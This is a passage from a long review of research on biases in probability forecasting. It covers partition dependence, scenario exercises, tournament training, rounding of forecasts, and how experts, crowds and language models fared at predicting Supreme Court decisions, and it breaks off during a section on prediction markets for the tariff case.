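"Will Sunday be hotter than every other day next week?" suggests two possibilities, yes and no. "Will the hottest day next week be Sunday?" suggests seven, one for each day. The event is the same, but people who know nothing about the weather might start from 50% in the first case and 14% in the second. Fox and Rottenstreich reported in 2003 that people's answers are biased towards these starting points. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated four of Fox and Rottenstreich's experiments online with 603 Americans. They registered their hypotheses and most of their analysis in advance.

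The table gives the average estimates, with the equal share that each wording suggests in brackets.

| Question | Yes-or-no wording | Wording that suggests more categories |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day next week | 31.9% (50%) | 26.7% (14%) |
| A sports result | 27.7% (50%) | 25.1% (14%) |
| A result for one of 30 large companies | 19.8% (50%) | 18.0% (3%) |
| A weather event that covers five of seven possibilities | 56.8% (50%) | 66.9% (71%) |
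| A job candidate gets an offer | 59.9% (50%) | 47.5% (10%) |

Every difference is in the expected direction, but the one for companies could easily be due to chance, and the one for sport was statistically significant on only one of two tests. The job question is the closest to regulatory forecasting because participants had some evidence, an excerpt from a letter of recommendation. Changing the wording still moved the average by 12 percentage points. A regulatory forecaster faces an equivalent choice between asking whether an agency will sue a particular company next and asking which of ten companies it will sue next.

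The effect on decisions was weaker. In the 2003 experiments, 23% of participants chose a risky payment over a safer one when the wording suggested two categories, and 11% did so when it suggested more than two. In the replication, the figures were 21% and 24%, so the gap disappeared. Most effects on probability estimates were also smaller than in 2003.

Ding and Feldman call the replication mostly successful, while FORRT's *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists it as mixed. Ding and Feldman had decided beforehand that success meant finding the effect in at least three of the four experiments. One experiment included the first three questions in the table, and they decided only after collecting the data that it would count as a success if two of the three questions showed the effect. Without that decision, the result would have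 been two out of four, which their rule describes as mixed. Overall, there is good evidence that wording shifts probabilities but little good evidence that it changes what people then do.

Checking that a forecaster's probabilities add up to 100% will not usually reveal this bias. Participants also estimated the probability that each event would not happen, and the two estimates generally added up to about 100%, except for the company question in its many-category form. A forecaster can therefore give 60% for "yes" and 40% for "no" and still have been influenced by the number of options.

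Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, ran five experiments on separate events and continuous quantities and found that even leading experts in decision analysis showed the bias. Fox and Clemen think people start by giving every category an equal probability and then adjust too little for what they know. The bias was smaller when participants knew more about the subject. On that evidence, a lawyer who has followed a dozen similar cases should be less biased than a generalist, and both should show more bias when forecasting the first law of its kind than the tenth.

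Fox and Clemen connect their results to earlier experiments with fault trees, which are diagrams of the ways a system can fail. When researchers leave some branches out of the diagram, people move too little of the missing probability to the branch for all other causes. This is called pruning bias, and much the same would happen if a planner left mixed rulings to an "other result" category. People may do this because they forget whatever the diagram omits, misunderstand what each category covers, or take the list as a hint about what the researcher expects. Fox and Clemen conclude that these explanations cannot fully account for partition dependence. If they are right, reminding forecasters about mixed rulings will help, but the number of categories will still affect their answers.

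Giving a range instead of a single probability does not reliably remove the influence of the number of categories. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports two experiments in which people without special training gave a lower and an upper probability for each event. Their ranges also depended on the number of categories, although they could have answered "between 0 and 100%" if they knew nothing.

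People may make a related mistake when they divide a budget among scenarios. In *Partition dependence in financial aid distribution to income categories*, members of an American college community decided how the college should divide its aid among income groups. They gave more to poorer households, but the amount for households with incomes of $75,000 or less changed dramatically with the way the researchers had grouped the incomes, even though many participants received financial aid themselves. Results for everyday choices are less consistent. Reichelson, Zax and colleagues (2018), in *Partition Dependence in Consumer Choice*, could not reliably reproduce an experiment in which people spread their choices across bowls of sweets, although Feldman's group later did. Splitting a company's compliance budget over four scenarios is more like dividing financial aid than choosing sweets, but none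 of these experiments involved people spending an employer's money.

### Whether markets correct the bias

*How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field* (Sonnemann, Camerer and colleagues, 2013) reports four studies of prediction markets, all with prices consistent with a bias towards giving each listed outcome an equal share of the probability. Economists might expect markets to remove a bias that affects individuals, because traders can profit from one another's mistakes. The studies used experimental markets and records of real betting on official economic statistics and horse races. According to Caltech's *Psychology Influences Markets*, the participants included well-informed traders at major financial institutions, and the racing data covered nine years.

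Records of real markets are weaker evidence on their own, because organisers often divide a statistic into ranges that seem about equally likely, and prices close to equal shares would then be accurate. In the laboratory, researchers can vary the categories while keeping everything else the same. Sonnemann and colleagues argue that an alternative explanation might account for any one of their four studies, but that no single alternative can account for all of them.

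A market on a Supreme Court case could have two contracts, "upheld" and "not upheld", or five, three of them for different kinds of mixed ruling. Based on these findings, the five-contract market would probably give mixed rulings a higher total price. Contracts on a little-known state law may be more vulnerable to this effect than those on horse races or economic statistics, because fewer traders know enough to correct the price.

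### Optimistic and pessimistic scenarios

Companies often give their forecasters a favourable and an unfavourable scenario and then ask for a number. Researchers have studied this practice much less than the Linda problem. Önkal, Sayım and Gönül (2013), in *Scenarios as channels of forecast advice*, noted that researchers had paid little attention to scenarios as a way of communicating forecasts. They compared forecasts made with and without scenarios, and compared averages of individual predictions with figures that groups had agreed on. Ten years later, Önkal, Gönül and Goodwin (2023), in *Supporting Judgment in Predictive Analytics*, still described the experimental work as scarce.

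Önkal, Gönül and Goodwin reviewed earlier research on scenarios and found mixed results. Scenarios sometimes led forecasters to underestimate uncertainty and made them more willing to accept a single figure from a statistical model. The researchers then ran an experiment in which they varied how optimistic and how extreme the scenarios were and had both individuals and groups make predictions. The results generally agreed with the review.

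This is consistent with the arithmetic of best and worst cases. Planners who average two very extreme cases with a middle one make the future look more uncertain than it is, but they are following a formula, while the people in the experiments made their own forecasts after reading scenarios. Suppose the delay before a rule takes effect has a mean of 24 months and a standard deviation of 6, as in the earlier example. A forecaster who reads the scenarios and then claims to be 80% sure of a range of 20 to 28 months will be right only about half the time.

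The experiments gave people a model's forecast to rely on, but forecasters of regulation seldom have one. They may instead have a lawyer's best guess or a date in a draft bill, and it is uncertain whether scenarios would make them trust those more.

### What reduces the distortions

Small changes to a question can prevent many conjunction mistakes. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of the men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Of 147 students, 65% gave a higher figure for the second, which is impossible. Other groups answered slightly different versions of the question.

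| Change to the question | Share who made the mistake |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Also estimate the percentage of men over 55 first | 31% |
| Ask how many of 100 men, in place of a percentage | 25% |
| Both changes | 11% |

Forecasters can easily copy the first change by writing down the chance of a law and the chance of a huge data leak before estimating the chance that Congress passes a law after such a leak. Counting cases out of 100 requires a set of similar laws. Neither method is certain to work when a story fits very well. When researchers reworded the simpler statement in the Linda problem to say that she was a bank teller "whether or not" she was active in the feminist movement, 57% of students still made the mistake.

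Correcting for the number of categories takes more work. Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, use a model that includes a pull towards equal shares, as in the earlier example of a bill. They present preliminary evidence that a simple method based on this model reduces partition dependence.

Under a model of this kind, asking the question twice with different categories can help recover the forecaster's real belief. In that example, the forecaster reported an 18% chance of passing on a form with two categories, and 24% after "passes" was divided into four. An equal split across the categories would give passing 50% on the first form and 80% on the second. The equal split rose by 30 points and the answer by 6, so the split must have had a weight of 6/30, or 20%. Removing it from the 18% gives the forecaster's real belief,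 (18 − 0.2 × 50) / 0.8 = 10%.

In practice, people remember their earlier answers. In *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys*, Prava, Clemen and colleagues (2016) model online and workbook surveys in which earlier answers pull later ones towards them. If the forecaster in the example remembered the 18% and gave 21% the second time, the same calculation would give the equal split a weight of 10% and put the real belief at about 14%. It is safer to give each form to a different randomly chosen group and compare the averages, although few organisations have enough experts on a single law to do so.

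Adding a category for mixed rulings is simpler, but it can lead forecasters to overestimate how likely such rulings are. Suppose the equal split has a weight of 20% and there are three categories. A forecaster who believes a mixed ruling has a 30% chance will report about 31%, but one who believes it has a 5% chance will report about 11%. The extra category helps most where mixed rulings are common, so forecasters should check how often courts have made them in similar cases before relying on the answer.

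### Scenario prompts for language models

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can also make forecasts, and researchers can give them the same instructions they give people. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) gave four models from 2024 100 yes-or-no questions about subjects such as economics, elections, conflict and technology. They compared a plain request for a probability with 37 longer prompts. One contained an instruction to analyze hypothetical scenarios, and others contained instructions to break the event into parts, think in terms of frequencies or avoid anchoring on an initial figure.

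On the shorter Brier formula, the models' average scores were between 0.208 and 0.227, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%. The scenario prompt improved the score by 0.007 and breaking the event into parts worsened it by 0.007, but neither difference was statistically significant. Thinking in frequencies gave the largest improvement, 0.014, which was also not significant. Only two prompts had a clear effect, and both made the forecasts worse. One told the model to use Bayesian reasoning, which means starting from an initial probability and revising it with each piece of evidence. The other told it to propose several answers, evaluate them and select one.

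The scenario prompt moved forecasts only slightly towards the extremes. The models' forecasts were on average 13.4 percentage points away from 50% after the plain request and 14.7 points away after the scenario prompt. They were 16.7 points away when the models broke the event into parts and 19.9 when they used Bayesian reasoning.

The researchers' second study included two models that reason at length before answering, and again no prompt reliably improved the forecasts. Much stronger models have appeared since and may respond differently. The yes-or-no questions also left no room for a mixed outcome, so they couldn't test whether the models would overlook one.

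## Field experiments with experts and tournament forecasters

The laboratory experiments mostly involved short questions whose answers nobody checked. The psychologist Philip Tetlock took part in two larger projects that compared people's political forecasts with what happened. Working through scenarios seemed to make experts' forecasts worse in the first project, while a short lesson on scenarios improved volunteers' forecasts in the second.

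### Scenario exercises on Canada and Japan

For his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock recruited 284 people whose work included commenting or advising on political and economic trends. By 2003 he had collected 82,361 forecasts (Tschoegl and Armstrong, 2007, *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*). In a typical question, an expert rated the likelihood of each of three outcomes from 0 to 10, and the ratings were supposed to add up to 10. Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, gives the example of economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%.

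Tetlock's experts did little or no better than well-informed people from other fields. They often did worse than they would have by treating all three outcomes as equally likely, which always earns a Brier score of 0.67. This offers some support for weighting scenarios equally, but Tetlock's three categories covered every possible outcome, and most sets of scenarios do not.

Tetlock sorted the experts by how they thought, using Isaiah Berlin's distinction between hedgehogs and foxes. Hedgehogs interpret events through one favourite theory, while foxes draw on many ideas and tolerate ambiguity. Foxes were usually more accurate. They also forecast better in their own fields than outside them, whereas hedgehogs forecast worse in their own, according to Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*.

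Tetlock tested scenario exercises, which consultants sell as a cure for overconfidence, on two subjects: the possible break-up of Canada and the future of the Japanese economy. Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities added up to about 100%. After imagining a range of futures in growing detail, such as Quebec leaving and the other provinces going separate ways, they rated every outcome as more likely. The average expert's probabilities for Canada then added up to 158%, according to Econlib, an economics website.

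People who knew the subject showed the unpacking effect that support theory predicts. In a chapter-by-chapter review of *Expert Political Judgment*, LeCompte adds that the effect grew with the amount of detail and was stronger for scenarios of change than for scenarios in which things stayed the same.

An invented example shows how such a total can affect a forecast. Suppose an expert thinks Congress has a 30% chance of passing a privacy law this year, split evenly among three kinds of law. After a workshop on how each kind might pass, the expert's probabilities add up to 158%. The last column shows each figure divided by 1.58, which brings the total back to 100%.

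| Outcome | Before | After | After, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No law | 70% | 68% | 43% |
| Strict law | 10% | 30% | 19% |
| Weak law | 10% | 30% | 19% |
| Law for minors only | 10% | 30% | 19% |
| Total | 100% | 158% | 100% |

Rescaling raises the forecast chance of some law passing from 30% to 57%, although the expert has learned nothing new about Congress. The Brier score worsens from 0.12 to 0.43 if no law passes and improves from 1.32 to 0.91 if one does. The rescaled forecast is better on average only if the real chance of a law is above about 43%.

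Forecasters can correct the error without rescaling, and Tetlock's two types of expert corrected it differently when he pointed it out. LeCompte writes that hedgehogs tended to return to their original forecasts, the equivalent of the "before" column. Foxes moved towards the relative probabilities they had formed during the exercise, so their corrected forecasts kept more of the distortion.

### Why open-minded specialists did worst

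Specialists were more affected by the scenarios than people from other fields, and foxes more than hedgehogs, so foxes who specialised in the subject were affected most. These are the people a company would normally want to ask. Specialists may be vulnerable because they know enough to fill a story with convincing detail. Hedgehogs dismissed scenarios that did not fit their theories, which protected them from taking unlikely ones too seriously.

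Tetlock's result seems to conflict with Fox and Clemen's finding that people who know more about a subject are less swayed by the number of categories on a form, but the tasks differed. Fox and Clemen's participants judged categories given to them, and knowledge gave them a reason to move away from equal probabilities. Tetlock's experts had to imagine how each future could come about, and knowledge made that easier. A lawyer who knows many similar cases may therefore be fairly resistant to bias when judging a list of possible rulings, but more prone to it after imagining how a court might reach each one.

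The evidence that scenarios made forecasts less accurate is weaker than the evidence that they pushed total probabilities above 100%. The experts raised their probabilities for events that did not happen, and Overcoming Bias reports that the foxes' scores worsened while the hedgehogs' stayed the same. LeCompte describes the evidence for lower accuracy as limited. The experiments covered only two topics, and if Canada had broken up, the same rise in probability would have improved the scores, although the 158% total would still have been a mistake.

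There is still some reason to expect lower accuracy elsewhere, because forecasters across the whole project gave too much probability to change, and specialists did this more than others. An exercise that makes change seem even more likely will usually add to that error. Forecasters of technology regulation could easily make the same mistake, since bills that would change the law often fail.

Scenario exercises did reduce hindsight bias. People tend to remember their old forecasts as more accurate than they were, and hedgehogs did this more than foxes. Exercises about conditions at the time of the forecast partly corrected both groups' memories. But when experts imagined alternative histories, their probabilities again added up to well over 100%, and foxes made this mistake more than hedgehogs. A company can avoid most of the memory problem by writing down each probability with its date.

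### A lesson on scenarios in the forecasting tournament

The second project was the IARPA tournament. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes randomised experiments that Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, ran among its own forecasters. In the first year, from September 2011 to April 2012, the team had 1,593 volunteers, not counting those who traded in a prediction market. All 1,593 had at least a bachelor's degree.

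The researchers randomly assigned each volunteer to scenario training, probability training or no training. Each training was an interactive module that took about 45 minutes, and volunteers could revisit it during the year. The researchers also randomly assigned volunteers to work alone, alone with access to the distribution of other people's forecasts, or in an online team of up to 25. Volunteers then forecast events such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 2012, and could update their forecasts until each question closed.

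In the scenario module, people learned to generate new futures, consider more possibilities and use decision trees, diagrams that divide the future into branches with a probability on each. It also included warnings against overpredicting change, writing incoherent scenarios and giving probabilities that add up to more than 100%. These warnings cover the main faults in Tetlock's earlier exercises. In the probability module, people learned to look for base rates, average estimates from models, polls and expert panels, and guard against overconfidence.

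Eighty-five questions counted towards the first year's scores. Forecasters with scenario training were more accurate than those with none, and forecasters with probability training were more accurate still. The difference between the two kinds of training had a p-value of 0.026, meaning that a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 2.6% of the time if the two were equally effective. Because forecasters chose which questions to answer, the researchers adjusted these comparisons for the difficulty of each question.

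The table gives average Brier scores, calculated with the longer formula, for people who worked alone on questions that stayed open for at least a month.

| Training | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Scenario | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Probability | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

The gains are real but small. On a yes-or-no question, an improvement from 0.44 to 0.40 is like raising the probability assigned to the correct answer from 53% to 55%.

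The benefit of scenario training also seems to have faded sooner than that of probability training. Averaged across all three ways of working, scenario training improved scores by 0.04 in the first week and by less than 0.01 after that, while probability training improved them by about 0.06 in the first week and 0.04 in both later periods. Thinking of more possibilities may be most useful when a question is new and there is little news about it, although the differences between individual cells of the table are small, and some may be due to chance.

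Working in a team made more difference than either module by the end of a question. In the last week, untrained team members scored 0.22, compared with 0.29 for people who worked alone after either kind of training. Scenario planning is usually a group activity, so a company whose forecasts improve after a workshop can't tell whether the scenarios or the discussion caused the improvement. Tschoegl and Armstrong warn that experts in unstructured groups become more confident without becoming more accurate, but the tournament's teams received extra training in how to explain their forecasts, demand evidence and criticise one another constructively.

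Scenario training also did not push forecasts too far towards 0 or 100%. All three groups were overconfident, but the untrained forecasters were the most overconfident. Forecasts of 100% were right only about 70% of the time when made in the first fifth of the time a question was open, and about 90% of the time when made in the last fifth. Mellers and colleagues attribute this to people not updating their forecasts.

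Training did not help on every question. One question, posed on 1 September 2011, was whether a confrontation in the South or East China Sea would kill someone by the end of the year. The best forecasters began at roughly 20%, the base rate for a four-month period, and lowered their estimates as the months passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored worse than untrained people working alone, averaging 1.44 against 1.31, which correspond to steady forecasts of about 15% and 19%. A scenario might have prepared people for the killing, but it would probably also have raised their estimates for many confrontations that never happened.

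### Later years of training

The Good Judgment Project trained forecasters for three more years, and its later results cast some doubt on the ranking of the two modules. Among 384 first-year forecasters who had each tried more than 30 questions, scenario training improved scores by 11% over no training and probability training by 10%, a difference too small to be meaningful. The smaller group made a real gap harder to detect, but active participants most resemble professional forecasters. It is safer to conclude that both modules helped than that probability training is clearly better.

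Results from later years don't separate the effects of the two modules, because from the second year the project combined material from both into one. Forecasters who took the combined module beat untrained ones by 12% in the second year, 6% in the third and 7% in the fourth. The training never took more than about an hour.

In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick boxes for the lessons they had used in a forecast. Those who said they had compared the event with similar past cases tended to score better. Using the lessons on political reasoning, which included watching for unexpected "wildcard" events, was not linked to better scores. People may have used comparisons mainly on questions where good comparisons existed, and those questions may have been easier. The pattern still fits the idea that base rates accounted for much of the gain in accuracy, which is a problem for anyone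 forecasting the first law of its kind, because there are few similar past cases to draw on.

### What is lost by rounding

Planners who dislike exact probabilities sometimes use labels such as "likely" and "unlikely". The tournament's records allow a rough test of how much accuracy labels lose. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues took 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people had made on 380 yes-or-no questions between 2011 and 2015. They divided the scale from 0 to 100% into categories, replaced every forecast with the midpoint of its category, and rescored the results. With three equal categories, for instance, every forecast above 67% became 83.3%.

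The table gives the average increase in the Brier score, so a larger figure means a greater loss of accuracy. Superforecasters are the top 2% of performers from a previous year.

| Forecasters | Seven categories, as in US intelligence guidelines | Three equal categories | Two equal categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.7% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, working in teams | 0.8% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
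| Superforecasters | 6.1% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

Rounding did not help any of these groups on average, although it could have, because it pulls the most extreme forecasts back towards the middle and many people are overconfident. The very large figures for superforecasters partly reflect how low their scores were to begin with. If someone gives 3% to an event that does not happen, rounding the forecast to 25% makes the score about 70 times worse, but both scores are small. The median loss for superforecasters was 55% with three categories and 142% with two.

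Most people's forecasts lose almost no accuracy when they use seven well-chosen categories instead of exact percentages. A team that says a bill is "very unlikely" to pass can do nearly as well as one that says 12%, as long as everyone knows what range the words cover. Without that agreement, words can mislead badly. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, America's military chiefs privately put the chance that Cuban exiles would topple Fidel Castro at about 30%. They told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success", and he took this to mean that the odds were good.

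Three categories can be too few for a business decision. In the earlier example of a platform preparing for a warning-label law, the cheapest choice depended on whether the law's chance of being upheld was above or below about 15%. The company could not tell which from a label of "low" that covers everything up to 33%. Calling every scenario plausible is even vaguer, since the word could cover both a 5% chance and a 60% one.

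These results may not apply to people who forecast in words. Everyone in the study chose a number first, and people who think in labels from the start might reason differently. The average forecast was made 76 days before its question closed, so the data do not show whether precise numbers are useful for a law that may take five years to reach the Supreme Court.

### Reconciling the two results

Tetlock's exercises and the tournament training both involved thinking about several futures. In the exercises, experts built detailed stories about one country and then judged how likely the stories were. The tournament volunteers learned a general lesson that they could apply to dozens of unrelated questions over several months, and they received scores on their forecasts. They never had to write a full scenario before forecasting, so the tournament did not test scenario planning as consultants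 practise it.

Most of the tournament questions were yes-or-no, so forecasters had little chance to make the most obvious error in Tetlock's exercises, which was assigning probabilities that added up to far more than 100%. A forecaster of a court ruling with five possible outcomes is more exposed to that error. Even on yes-or-no questions, scenario thinking could have made "yes" seem too likely.

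Tetlock's evidence on accuracy came from two subjects on which the changes people imagined happened not to occur. Mellers and colleagues compared randomly assigned groups on 85 questions, which is much stronger evidence about accuracy. But the scenario module they tested was a package, and it may have worked because people considered more futures, because the warnings stopped them from overrating those futures, or because simply having a lesson made them more careful.

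The two results are compatible if imagining futures helps people notice what they have missed but also inflates the probability of whatever they imagine. The warnings would then remove some of the inflation and keep the benefit. If so, a team forecasting a privacy law should write down the chance that any law passes before it discusses scenarios, and then divide that figure among the kinds of law. If the total rises during the discussion, someone should be able to name the fact or argument that raised it, rather than just a better story about how the law might pass.

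Researchers could test this reading by randomly assigning forecasters to four groups: one that writes scenarios, one that receives only the warnings, one that does both and one that does neither. All four would need to forecast the same regulatory questions, and those questions would need to have a mix of outcomes.

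## Scored forecasts of court decisions

The US Supreme Court provides one of the longest records of scored legal forecasts. It decides about 60 argued cases a year and usually makes each justice's vote public. For more than 20 years, researchers have collected forecasts before the rulings and counted how many were right, so they can compare experts, crowds and algorithms. The record is less useful for studying scenarios, because nearly all the forecasters had to choose between two outcomes, and researchers classified mixed rulings as one or the other.

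### A rule that is hard to beat

A forecaster who always predicts that the Supreme Court will reverse the lower court's decision will usually be right. The Court chooses most of its cases, and the justices tend to pick those they think the lower court may have got wrong. *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court* (Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, 2016) put the share of reversals at 63% over the previous 35 terms. In the 2024 term, which began in October 2024 and ended the following summer, the share was 73%, or 41 of 56 cases. A forecaster with 60% accuracy would have done worse than this simple rule in both periods, and one with 75% accuracy would have beaten it by only about two percentage points in the 2024 term.

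The best simple rule changes over time. In Katz and colleagues' data, which go back to 1816, only 40% of cases ended in reversal. A forecaster relying on the whole record would therefore still predict that the Court will affirm, a rule that has done badly for the past 50 years. They found that looking back about ten terms worked nearly as well as any other period.

A forecast of "reverse" can be turned into a forecast about a regulation only if one knows which side won in the lower court, because a reversal can either uphold the regulation or strike it down. In *TikTok v. Garland*, in the 2024 term, the Court affirmed the lower court's decision, which left in place a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas*, it reversed a ruling against the nuclear regulator, and the regulator's decision stood.

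### Law professors against six facts

*Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decision Making*, by Martin, Quinn and colleagues, compares a statistical model's forecasts for the 2002 term with those of 83 legal experts. The model used six facts about each case: the appeals court it came from, the area of law, the type of petitioner, the type of respondent, whether the lower court's ruling was liberal or conservative, and whether the petitioner had raised a constitutional argument. The researchers fitted the model to the 628 cases that the same nine justices had already decided.

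The experts were 71 academics and 12 appellate lawyers, and 38 of them had clerked for Supreme Court justices. They forecast cases in their own fields and could use any information they liked. The researchers published the forecasts for each case before the Court heard it.

"The Supreme Court Forecasting Project" compared a statistical model with legal experts in predicting decisions from the Court's 2002 term. The model correctly predicted 51 of 68 outcomes, or 75%. The experts got 101 of 171 forecasts right, or 59.1%. Always predicting reversal would have been right more often than that over the 35 terms that Katz and colleagues examined. The experts predicted individual votes slightly better than the model, with 67.9% right against 66.7%. They did worse on outcomes partly because they were worst at predicting Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, whose vote often decided the case.

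The size of the gap between 75% and 59.1% is uncertain. Its p-value is 0.025, but this calculation treats different experts' forecasts of the same case as independent. The majority of each case's experts was right in 40 cases and wrong in 21, and the experts were evenly split in seven. With one majority forecast per case, the p-value is 0.067 if ties count as mistakes and 0.26 if the experts would have broken the ties with their usual accuracy.

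The experts did better than the model on cases about court procedure. In one case, about whether a company could move a worker's lawsuit from state to federal court, all three experts correctly predicted a unanimous decision to affirm, while the model predicted a 5–4 reversal. Challenges to agency rules often depend on similar technical questions, such as whether a company has the right to sue, so legal knowledge may help more there than the overall result suggests.

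### Crowds with a track record

In 2009 the law professor Josh Blackman launched FantasySCOTUS, a free online league in which players predict each justice's vote. The best players got up to 85% of cases right, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Justice Alito* (2026). *Crowdsourcing accurately and robustly predicts Supreme Court decisions* (Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, 2017) analysed the forecasts of 7,284 players on 425 cases from the 2011 to 2016 terms. The forecast of a simple majority of players was right 66.4% of the time, compared with 64.6% for always predicting reversal, a difference of about eight cases.

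The researchers then simulated 277,201 ways of combining the forecasts. They varied how many cases a player had to have predicted, how many of the top-ranked players to include and how much weight to give each one. They used only information available before each ruling.

| Method | Cases right |
|---|---|
| Always predict reversal | 64.6% |
| Simple majority of all players | 66.4% |
| Follow the most accurate player so far | 65.7% |
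| Follow the most accurate player with at least five past forecasts | 72.8% |
| Best of the 277,201 methods | 80.8% |

The best method used the 22 top-ranked players with at least five past forecasts and gave each about 10% less weight than the player ranked one place above. Its 80.8% accuracy is higher than such a crowd can be expected to achieve, because the researchers picked it from 277,201 methods after seeing all the results, and nobody in 2011 could have known which to use. The average method beat the rule of always predicting reversal by 9.5 percentage points, so about 74% is a fairer estimate for someone who had to choose in advance. All but eight of the methods beat the rule, so the advantage of weighting players by their records does not depend on choosing one particular method. The Good Judgment Project similarly found that the top 2% of its forecasters were much more accurate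 than the rest.

Comparisons between crowds and individual experts can depend on how the organisers treat missing forecasts. *FantasySCOTUS v. SCOTUSBlog* (Josh Blackman's Blog, 2011) compared the league's forecasts for the last 14 cases of a term with those of Tom Goldstein of SCOTUSblog, and reported that the crowd won, 79% to 64%. The crowd was right in 11 cases and Goldstein in nine, but he had made no forecast in two. Excluding those two cases raises his score to 75%, almost the same as the crowd's 79%.

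### A language model against the crowd

In *The Predictable Court*, Stiglitz (2026) trained a version of Llama 3.1, a language model that anyone can download, on cases from the 2010 to 2023 terms and tested it on the 2024 term. The training data came from the lower court's decision, the written arguments and the transcript of the oral argument, where the justices question each side's lawyers. The model gave a probability that each justice would vote to reverse, and a simulation turned these into a probability for the case.

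Stiglitz also reran two older methods on the same term.

| Forecaster | Cases right, 2024 term | Votes right |
|---|---|---|
| Stiglitz's language model | 82% | 74% |
| FantasySCOTUS crowd | 76% | 81% |
| Katz and colleagues' algorithm | 75% | 68% |
| Always predict reversal | 73% | 65% |
| A version of the 2002 statistical model | 72% | 68% |

The model and the crowd were right in a similar number of cases. The model was right in 46 of 56 cases. The crowd was right in 42 of 55, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Congratulations To Kirill Muzyka, Chief Justice of FantasySCOTUS for OT 2024* (2025). The two lists of cases differ slightly. Stiglitz also broke down the results of 54 cases by the size of the majority, and those figures imply 44 correct forecasts for the model and 42 for the crowd.

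A lead of two cases could easily be luck. If the model and the crowd were equally good and disagreed on ten cases, the model would lead by at least two cases 38% of the time. The crowd had been right 83% of the time in the previous term. In that term, according to Stiglitz, researchers who prompted general-purpose language models without further training got between 76% and 82% of cases right. The crowd had more information in both terms, because players could change their forecasts until shortly before a ruling, while Stiglitz's model had to finish forecasting when oral argument ended.

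The model strongly favoured reversal, the usual result, predicting it in 47 cases. It correctly predicted only seven of the 15 decisions in which the Court affirmed, and it missed five of the six unanimous ones, including the TikTok case. Stiglitz thinks it defaults to reversal when there is little evidence either way. This is a sensible way to maximise the number of correct predictions, but a company that wants warning of an affirmance would get it less than half the time.

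Unlike most of these researchers, Stiglitz publishes Brier scores as well as the share of correct calls. On the longer formula, where always answering 50% scores 0.5, the model scored 0.32 on case outcomes. Predicting reversal with certainty every time would have scored 0.54, but that baseline is easy to beat because the Brier score penalizes false certainty. Giving every case a 65% chance of reversal, close to the long-run rate, would have scored 0.41. The model also did better than that, but by much less.

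The model did best on cases decided in June, often the most controversial of the term, and got 90% of them right. Stiglitz attributes this to the justices' tendency to split along familiar ideological lines in such cases. Language models that rely on those lines can go wrong when the Court avoids the main dispute. In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) tested four leading models from 2025 on every argued case of the 2025 term. The models predicted too many ideologically divided decisions, especially in politically prominent cases that the Court settled on narrow, often technical grounds. Much of their accuracy on votes came from knowing how the justices usually line up, and standard accuracy measures overstated their ability.

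A human planner could make the same mistake, because a clash between two blocs of justices makes a better scenario than a ruling that the wrong party sued.

### What oral argument adds

Several of the forecasters with better records waited for the oral argument. Epstein's *Introduction to the Symposium* reports that Linda Greenhouse, who covered the Court for the *New York Times*, predicted 16 cases during the 2002 term, relying heavily on the arguments. Greenhouse was right in 12, wrong in two and partly right in two. Unlike the experts in the contest, Greenhouse could choose which cases to forecast, so the results are not strictly comparable. Kirill Muzyka, who won FantasySCOTUS in the 2024 term, also relied mainly on oral arguments and scored 4,840 of a possible 4,950 points, the equivalent of getting 484 of 495 votes right. Muzyka found technical cases about the meaning of statutes harder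 to predict than famous constitutional ones, because the justices often come to them without firm views.

Stiglitz trained a second version of the model without the arguments to measure how much they helped, and it was less accurate. The arguments greatly improved predictions for Justices Jackson and Sotomayor but barely improved them for Justices Alito, Thomas and Barrett.

Observers can also misread the justices' questions. *Chatrie v. United States* concerned geofence warrants, which police use to obtain location records for phones that were near a crime. Feldman (2026), in *How Statistically Predictable Were 2025/2026 Term Supreme Court Argued Case Outcomes?*, recounts that after the argument the Associated Press reported that the Court seemed inclined to allow the warrants. The Court later held, by six votes to three, that obtaining Chatrie's records was a search under the Fourth Amendment.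 After the argument, the National Law Review had published forecasts from three legal AI tools, all of which predicted that the Court would reverse the ruling against Chatrie, two by 5–4 and one by 7–2. One case is little evidence of whether such tools predict better than reporters, but in this one the general direction of the ruling was easier to predict than the vote.

### The tariff case on the prediction markets

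The best-known prediction market contracts on a court ruling concerned *Learning Resources v. Trump*, a case about whether a law on emergency economic powers allows the president to impose sweeping tariffs. On 2 September 2025, the two largest prediction markets, Polymarket and Kalshi, each opened a contract on whether the Supreme Court would rule in favour of the tariffs. Traders bet more than $10 million.

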